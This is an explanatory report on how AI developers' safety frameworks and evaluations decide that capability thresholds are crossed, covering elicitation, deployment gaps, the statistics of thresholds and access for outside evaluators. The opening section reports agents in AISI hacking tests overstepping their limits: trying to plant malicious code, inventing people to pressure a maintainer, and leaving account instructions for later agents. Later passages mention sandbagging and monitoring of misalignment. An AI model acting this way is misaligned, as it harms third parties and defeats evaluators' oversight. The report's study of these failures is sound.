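| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

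Faults in the exercise made this behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the task without going beyond its intended limits. AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do online. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so these faults don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI can't yet say when the agents registered that their targets were real, so the incident doesn't show how often models would act this way in ordinary use.

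The incident also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Those agents did not start from the same position as the others, so their results were not independent. Scores could also be too low on a task whose instructions made it look impossible.

AISI's case is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show off a developer's new model, which some commentators suspected of such incidents, according to the legal news service Out-Law. A government body discovered the behaviour and published its own mistakes. GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

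AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. Models had been given internet access by default in these tests, but staff now have to justify it.

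Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar events in October 2026. During tests involving another organisation, Trajectory Labs, agents probed Epoch's real website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

Tighter controls can make a test understate the danger, because a model may be unable to download a tool that a real attacker would have. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting copies of useful tools and websites inside the closed network, and by paying people to defend it. They can't copy the whole internet, though, so a failure in a closed test should count for less if the model was trying to reach something a real attacker could have used.

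## How do safety frameworks decide that a threshold has been crossed?

A developer has to decide how to safeguard a new model before it knows how people will use it, based on tests that can overstate or understate the model's abilities. The largest AI developers have published rules for this decision, called safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer has committed to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. A framework may also require a safety margin, which is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level the developer considers dangerous.

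Current company rules include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025, version 2) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its 2025 framework is still the foundation of its approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security.

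Safety frameworks have some legal force. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that a developer can sign the EU code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine may encourage companies to make vague promises, because these are harder to break than precise ones.

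### What the frameworks require

The table compares the rules for biological weapons, which all three companies cover.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "High": meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Each developer defines its own measurable tiers of risk |
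| Evidence | Tests and any other relevant evidence, with no set pass mark | Automated tests with trigger scores set in advance, then deeper studies if needed | "Early warning" tests and expert judgement, with alert thresholds | Model evaluations and other evidence about the risk |
| Elicitation | No specific rule | Approximate what the expected attacker could get, with almost no refusals and the best available scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolding and computing power | At least match the likely attackers |
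| Safety margin | No set size | No set size, but any result counts as a lower bound | A "safety buffer" of no stated size | Required, but the developer chooses the size |
| Retesting | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis for much more capable models | Before every major release or significant change to one | Before the first release of a new frontier model, and after material gains in ability | An updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models |
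| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

All the companies define their thresholds by what people could do with a model, not by a test score, so someone has to judge what a given score implies about that. OpenAI comes closest to a mechanical rule. Its staff choose trigger scores for the automated tests in advance, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The group can declare the threshold crossed or not crossed, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory trial. If every score is below its trigger, the group may stop there. A weak prompt or a missing tool in the automated tests could therefore lower the scores enough to prevent the more careful study that would have exposed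 the problem.

The baseline also affects the result. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. If they instead compared each new model with today's internet and chatbots, it might appear to add very little, even if a series of models had together made an attack much easier.

OpenAI has the most demanding elicitation rule of the three companies. Testers must use the model's most capable settings, and should train it further if OpenAI plans to release its weights. If a model may be sandbagging, testers must either overcome the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Google asks testers to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, but lets the testers decide how much scaffolding and computing power is appropriate.

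Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned two numerical rules, using 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and creating a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. The current version drops that duty too, and Anthropic now promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

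Anthropic was probably right that nobody could justify exactly 1% or exactly sixfold. But outsiders could have checked whether it had met those figures, and they can't do that with "significant effort".

Google sets its alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The size of the buffer between the alert and the dangerous level therefore depends on how fast models improve, and Google may test more often if progress speeds up. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges it still far from dangerous, Google can raise the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after seeing the score.

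### How the frameworks scored

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying the others.

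| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards, and checking results against thresholds | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much to accept | 17% | 39% |

In the last row, which is the most relevant to thresholds, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them. Stelling and colleagues also argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly.

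The low marks partly result from comparing a young industry with much older ones. They also measure what companies promised in writing, and a company's testers may do much more than its framework requires, or less. OpenAI's promise to match attackers' elicitation, for example, doesn't show that its testers did so. The study of gpt-oss is better evidence for that one model, because OpenAI described the attacker it had in mind and trained the model accordingly.

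Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since the assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's revision, welcomes a new, lower tier of thresholds but finds the governance section thin, since "the appropriate governance function" could be a committee of safety specialists or a single product executive. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

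Anthropic's February 2026 revision changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when it released Claude Opus 4, still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

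That argument has some merit, because the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. OpenAI and Google also allow themselves to consider what competitors have released, though OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. But if a developer can relax its rules because of its rivals, the public can't predict from a test result alone what the developer will do. When Anthropic relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

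### Shown to be dangerous, or not shown to be safe?

Two developers with the same threshold and the same test result could make opposite decisions if one acts only when the evidence shows that a model is dangerous and the other acts unless the evidence rules this out.

Suppose two developers each decide that a model becomes dangerous if it can solve 50% of a certain kind of task. Each has a model that solves 25 of 60 test tasks, or about 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 54%. The first developer concludes that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous, and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The second adds stronger safeguards because it can't exclude a true rate above 50%.

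If the model instead solves 250 of 600 tasks, the interval narrows to between 38% and 46%. The second developer can then rule out 50% on those tasks, at least with the elicitation it used, and release the model normally. A developer therefore gains from testing well under this rule, whereas under the first rule a small or careless test makes it easier to avoid safeguards, because weak evidence seldom shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

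The drawback of the second rule is that nobody can completely rule out a danger. A developer that accepts no doubt will restrict every model, including for biologists doing harmless work, so each developer has to decide how much doubt to accept.

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its rules at the time required it to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In its planning trial, people with Opus 4 had done much better than people with only the internet, but this did not prove that novices could make a weapon. Anthropic said it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It released Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which tighten security for the model's weights and use classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content.

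In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and applied the matching safeguards.

Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit from models of the same generation, though it was too small to rule one out. This doesn't show that either company was wrong, because both had to decide before the results existed. Waiting for proof would have meant holding the models back for months or releasing them without the safeguards.

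Turning on safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes early tests of a model called Astra. The company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability, the level above High. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day, while it was still testing the model.

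Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches Critical, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. With Astra, it tightened its controls, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It did not state whether these measures met the Critical standard, which it had not yet specified. A developer that can't rule out a danger may therefore respond less strongly than it would to a confirmed one. An intermediate response is reasonable, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify one in advance.

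### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic decided, based on what it expected to happen, that it had met a threshold for the automation of research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose its models normally improve each year as much as they would from nine times as much computing power. At twice that speed, they would make two years' progress in one. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so they would improve as much as they would from 81 times (9 × 9) as much computing power.

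For this threshold, Google and Anthropic can partly avoid the problem of elicitation. Google does not expect anyone else to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than it does, so it can look at how much its own work is speeding up. The deployment gap also matters less, because the evidence comes from real work. But the developer then has to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and computing power.

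In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, though its best tests of this ability had saturated. But on 2 November it told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and that in the past it had noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published afterwards, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

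Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents. On 9 November the company said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first statement is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

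ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. That doubling alone would not meet the threshold, which is defined relative to the progress expected without much help from AI. But for a company that has already missed one acceleration, acting on a forecast seems wiser than waiting for a clear measurement.

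Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic's framework allows such a pause but requires one only in particular circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors. The public could not have predicted the decision from the framework.

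### What METR found when it checked

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. In October 2026, three METR researchers did this for the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker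 than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that relies on a model's limited ability weakens with every new model. Anthropic's case also included claims that hidden misalignment was unlikely and that its monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm. As models improve, the case will have to rely more on those claims, which METR found poorly supported.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the same method would probably give it to a dangerous model too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model poses a high risk, and the method rates 95% of low-risk models and 70% of high-risk models as "low". A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only to about 16%. If the method rated just 10% of high-risk models as "low", the chance would fall to about 3%.

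METR's researchers called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR did not change any conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators have since gained more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes making embedded evaluators part of American law.

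Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the remaining problem of how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to reach a firm conclusion, or may reach one but be unable to show the public why.

METR ran into both problems in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's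 researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

In February and March 2026, METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR confirmed that the companies had not withheld anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But the closer an evaluator gets to a company's research methods, the more commercially valuable the evidence is likely to be, and the stronger the company's reason to keep it secret.

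Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accountant can audit a company because agreed rules define what counts as revenue. AI developers do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For now, an evaluator mostly adds a second expert judgement. That is useful, especially if the evaluator has no financial interest in the answer, but readers still have to trust it.

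Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. It also requires one if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report has significant redactions. Anthropic based its November decision on future models and said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether that decision alone would require a review. Anthropic has, however, already allowed reviews that were not required.

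### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a simpler kind of threshold. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

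A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To calculate its perplexity, a tester takes the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

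Perplexity has several advantages as a limit. Testers don't have to write prompts, build scaffolds or deal with refusals, and calculating it takes little compute, so they can use as much text as they like. It can also reveal differences between models that all get full marks on a set of puzzles. Developers would still have to agree on the text, keep it out of their training data, and adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

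Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Earlier experiments support the first objection. The best models did far better in AISI's hacking tests when given a higher token limit, but their perplexity on a fixed text would have stayed the same because the models had not changed. GPT-4 also became much more successful at METR's tasks after OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, which is a different skill from predicting ordinary text.

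A developer close to the limit could game a perplexity threshold by training its model to predict the test text slightly worse while leaving its skill at hacking or biology intact. Evaluators would then have to look for hidden ability, and would again face the elicitation problem that perplexity seemed to avoid.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, after models repeatedly misbehaved. A limit based on perplexity alone would give them a reason to speed it up again.

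## How should a threshold allow for both errors?

A test score can be too low because the testers failed to draw out a model's best performance, and too high because real conditions are harder than the test. A developer setting a threshold could ignore both errors if they reliably cancelled out.

### Do the errors cancel?

The two errors would cancel only if they were the same size for the same model, task and user, and there is no reason to expect that. The elicitation gap depends on how hard the testers tried compared with a determined user, and the deployment gap depends on how much the test differs from the real task. Both gaps vary widely. New scaffolding greatly helped GPT-4 Turbo with buffer overflows, but METR's better prompts and tools made little difference to GPT-4 on other tasks. Some of Epic's prediction tools did almost as well in outside studies as in Epic's own tests, while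 others did much worse. Two models with the same score may also need different corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some error-prone models have scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

If the two errors happen to cancel, an evaluator who corrects only one of them makes the estimate less accurate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model passes 30% of a set of proxy tasks. Its developer would consider it dangerous if a determined user could get it to succeed at more than 50% of the real tasks.

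The corrections are easiest to apply to the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a 60% success rate, the odds are 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. Working in odds avoids impossible answers. Doubling the success rate would give 120%, but doubling the odds gives 3, which is a success rate of 75%.

| Correction | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation multiplies the odds by | 2 | 1.2 to 3.33 |
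| Real conditions multiply the odds by | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.25 |

The second range goes above 1 because real work is sometimes easier than the test, for example when an attacker can use an approach that the testers ruled out.

The best estimate of the odds is 0.43 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.43, so the best estimate of the real success rate is still 30%. An evaluator who allowed only for better elicitation would have estimated 46%, and one who allowed only for real conditions, 18%.

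The uncertainty does not cancel. Suppose the two factors are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Multiplying the factors is then the same as adding their logarithms, and the calculation has five steps:

1. For elicitation, the top of the range is 3.33 ÷ 2 = 1.67 times the best estimate, and the natural logarithm of 1.67 is 0.51. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation is 0.51 ÷ 1.645 = 0.31.
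2. For real conditions, the same calculation gives 0.92 ÷ 1.645 = 0.56.
3. The combined standard deviation is √(0.31² + 0.56²) = 0.64.
4. The 90% range for the odds therefore runs from about 0.15 to 1.22, which means success rates from about 13% to 55%.
5. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1. This is 1.33 standard deviations above the best estimate, so the chance that the model exceeds the danger level is about 9%.

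Toxicologists have moved towards a similar method. They commonly set a safe exposure to a chemical by taking a dose that did no harm in a study and dividing it by 100, according to *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. The 100 is usually two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes a proposal to replace each fixed factor with a lognormal range that has a median of about 3 and a 95th percentile of 10. If two such factors are independent, the 95th percentile of their product is about 51, so multiplying their separate 95th percentiles to get 100 is about twice as cautious as intended.

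The same thing happens with the AI model. Multiplying the top of one range by the top of the other gives a success rate of 64%, while the top of the combined range is 55%. A developer that assumes the worst at every stage therefore has a wider safety margin than it realises.

### How likely does danger have to be?

A 9% chance of danger may or may not justify stronger safeguards, depending on the costs of the two mistakes. Call the chance of danger *p*, the cost of a miss *M* and the cost of a false alarm *F*. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. With them, it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The developer should add the safeguards when the first loss is larger:

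*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If *r* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm (*M* ÷ *F*), this becomes:

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

When *p* is 9%, the developer should act if it thinks a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If it thought a miss was only five times as bad (*r* = 5), it would wait until the chance reached 17%, and if it thought a miss was 100 times as bad (*r* = 100), it would act at 1%.

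Medicine has a rule of the same form, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits to Pauker and Kassirer. They asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Doctors have not used the rule widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. The rule can also be used to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% but not if it were lower, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a developer that declines to act on a 9% chance of danger is implicitly treating a miss as less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

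The harm from a miss is easy to overestimate. It should include only harm that the safeguards would have prevented, so *r* is half as large if they would stop only half the attacks. It should also be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, which is much less than the harm from the worst attack. If a dangerous model has one chance in 100 of contributing to a disaster, the harm from a miss is about a hundredth of the harm from the disaster. For a disaster that kills many people, even that may be far more than the harm from a false alarm.

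People will disagree about *r*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes this about the thresholds that decide which companies need an audit, because some people mind unnecessary audits more and others mind missing a dangerous company more. A developer also has a conflict of interest, because it bears most of the harm from a false alarm while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set *r*, or at least to require developers to publish the value they use.

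### What if the ranges are wrong?

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. "Wider" and "narrower" refer to the logarithms of the factors.

| Assumption | Best estimate | 90% range | Chance of exceeding 50% | Act if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 30% | 13–55% | 9% | 10 |
| The factors tend to rise together (correlation 0.5) | 30% | 11–60% | 13% | 6.5 |
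| One tends to fall as the other rises (correlation −0.5) | 30% | 16–49% | 4% | 24 |
| The 30% score comes from only 60 tasks | 30% | 12–57% | 11% | 8 |
| Both ranges are half as wide | 30% | 20–42% | 0.4% | 250 |
| Both ranges are twice as wide | 30% | 5–78% | 25% | 3 |
| Better elicitation triples the odds | 39% | 18–65% | 24% | 3 |

The factors might rise together if the people who get the most out of a model are also the best at coping with real conditions. But if heavy elicitation mostly exploits a test's quirks, one might fall as the other rises, because the largest gains would be the least likely to carry over to real work. Both effects seem plausible, and they may well differ between hacking and biology.

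The widths of the ranges matter most. Halving them gives a 0.4% chance of danger and doubling them gives 25%, though the best estimate stays at 30%. The forecasts of when a model would match top virologists suggest that experts' ranges can easily be too narrow. The shape of the distribution matters too. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* cites a study in which changing the assumed distributions led to different conclusions about the same chemical.

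The 9% is therefore only a rough estimate. The calculation is still useful because it lets other people dispute each number and shows which new evidence would help most. The chance of danger would fall from 9% to 6% if perfect elicitation confirmed that the first factor was exactly 2, but to 0.3% if a perfect realistic trial confirmed that the second was exactly 0.5. This developer should fund a realistic trial next, but one that had barely tried to elicit its model's abilities might learn more from better elicitation.

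### How gaps in testing delay an alarm

The worked example covers one AI system at one point in time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens as AI systems become steadily more dangerous and tests cover some levels of danger better than others.

They measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. A test for a level that the system hasn't reached always fails, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests have the same detection rate *k* at every level, and a system has reached level *y*, the chance that they show it has passed a threshold *T* is:

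1 − e^(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

Tests with a detection rate of 2 have an 86% chance of detecting a system one level past the threshold, compared with 39% for tests with a rate of 0.5. Once the system has passed the lowest levels, tests also underestimate the danger by about 1 ÷ *k* levels on average, where *k* is the detection rate. This is half a level for the stronger tests and two levels for the weaker ones.

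Bova and colleagues then put the threshold at level 5 and let danger rise by one level per time step. In a second scenario, the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators had no money for harder tests. The delays in the table are averages over the cases where the evaluators eventually notice.

| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
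| Stronger, at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weaker, at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| Stronger, but very few above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weaker, and very few above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 |

If the threshold lies beyond the range that is tested well, the chance of never noticing that a system has crossed it is above 80%, however good the easier tests are. But if evaluators put all their effort into harder tests, they badly underestimate the danger until systems reach the level those tests measure, and may be unprepared when the tests detect it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

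In this model, a safety margin helps by giving the tests more chances to detect danger. In the table's worst case, setting the alert at level 4 instead of level 5 reduces the chance of never detecting it from 41% to 25%.

These numbers are also illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations. The larger limitation is that their model has no false alarms, so a lower alert level always looks better. Choosing how low to set it requires something like the cost rule. Bova and colleagues also warn that staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then design new tests to justify doing so.

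### Should developers have to defend their assumptions?

A bare score hides all these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind a claim of safety and defend them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they identify three:

- The evaluators have thought of every route to harm that an attacker could find.
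- A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

The assumption about proxy tasks is stricter than it may seem. Suppose a model fails a test that asks it to write a complete laboratory protocol. If an attacker can find a protocol online and needs the model only to explain why an experiment went wrong, the failure is little evidence that the model can't help.

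Using today's tests to predict what future models can do requires more assumptions. Developers who look for less dangerous abilities as warning signs have to assume that these will appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for a scheduled test to catch them. In their companion paper on what evaluations can and cannot do, Barnett and Thiergart point out that one improvement in training could produce both kinds of ability at once. No safety margin, however wide, would then give any warning. They conclude that a test result can mark the latest point at which developers must act, but that waiting for one may be dangerous.

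The papers differ somewhat in their remedies. *Declare and Justify* would have regulators halt development if tests reveal an unacceptable danger, or if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. The companion paper recommends red lines much more conservative than they would need to be if tests were reliable. It also proposes that outsiders test a model first, then review and follow up on the developer's own tests.

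Publishing the assumptions would take little effort and make a developer's reasoning much easier to check. An outside expert can dispute the claim that better elicitation would multiply the odds by 1.2 to 3.33, but a statement that elicitation was adequate gives them nothing specific to dispute. Gringras and Salahshoor say that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one testing set-up if it leaves out the elicitation.

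Halting development is a much larger demand. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule could stop work on advanced models immediately. That would make sense to someone who thinks a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm, but not to someone who thinks it is ten times worse (*r* = 10).

Regulators could instead treat a poorly defended assumption as a reason to widen the range. In the worked example, doubling the width of both ranges raises the estimated chance of danger from 9% to 25%. The developer would have to use stronger safeguards until it produced better evidence, but it could keep working. This wouldn't help if the evaluators had overlooked a route to harm, since no range around the tested tasks would include it.

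### Cheap tests first, realistic tests second

Cheap automated tests can err on the side of false alarms if more realistic tests follow. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and leaves the thresholds for hazardous abilities until later.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A cheap test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. A realistic trial flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. If the two tests make their errors independently, the results are:

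| Procedure | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Realistic trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test only | 5 | 360 | 0 |
| Realistic trial only | 20 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Cheap test, then a trial for each flagged model | 24 | 36 | 455 |

Using both tests avoids most of the false alarms and requires less than half of the trials. But it misses dangerous models more often than either test alone, because safeguards apply only if both tests flag the model.

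The realistic trial therefore has to be likely to detect danger before a developer uses it to clear a model. Active Site's laboratory trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that removed safeguards whenever such a trial found no significant effect would clear about 64% of the models that had an effect of that size. The developer should remove safeguards only if the top of the confidence interval is below the danger level. The safeguards also need to be in place during the trial, which can take a year or more.

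### Lower and upper estimates

A hospital deciding whether to buy a product and a developer deciding whether to restrict one should worry about opposite errors, so a single figure won't suit both. In the worked example, an evaluator could report that the real success rate is probably between 13% and 55%. The hospital should plan around the lower figure, and the developer should pay more attention to the upper one when choosing safeguards.

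In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common minimum threshold for hacking that uses a lower estimate. Developers would strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every model would get the same software and 100 million tokens, and evaluators would fix the number of attempts in advance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for its success rate. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

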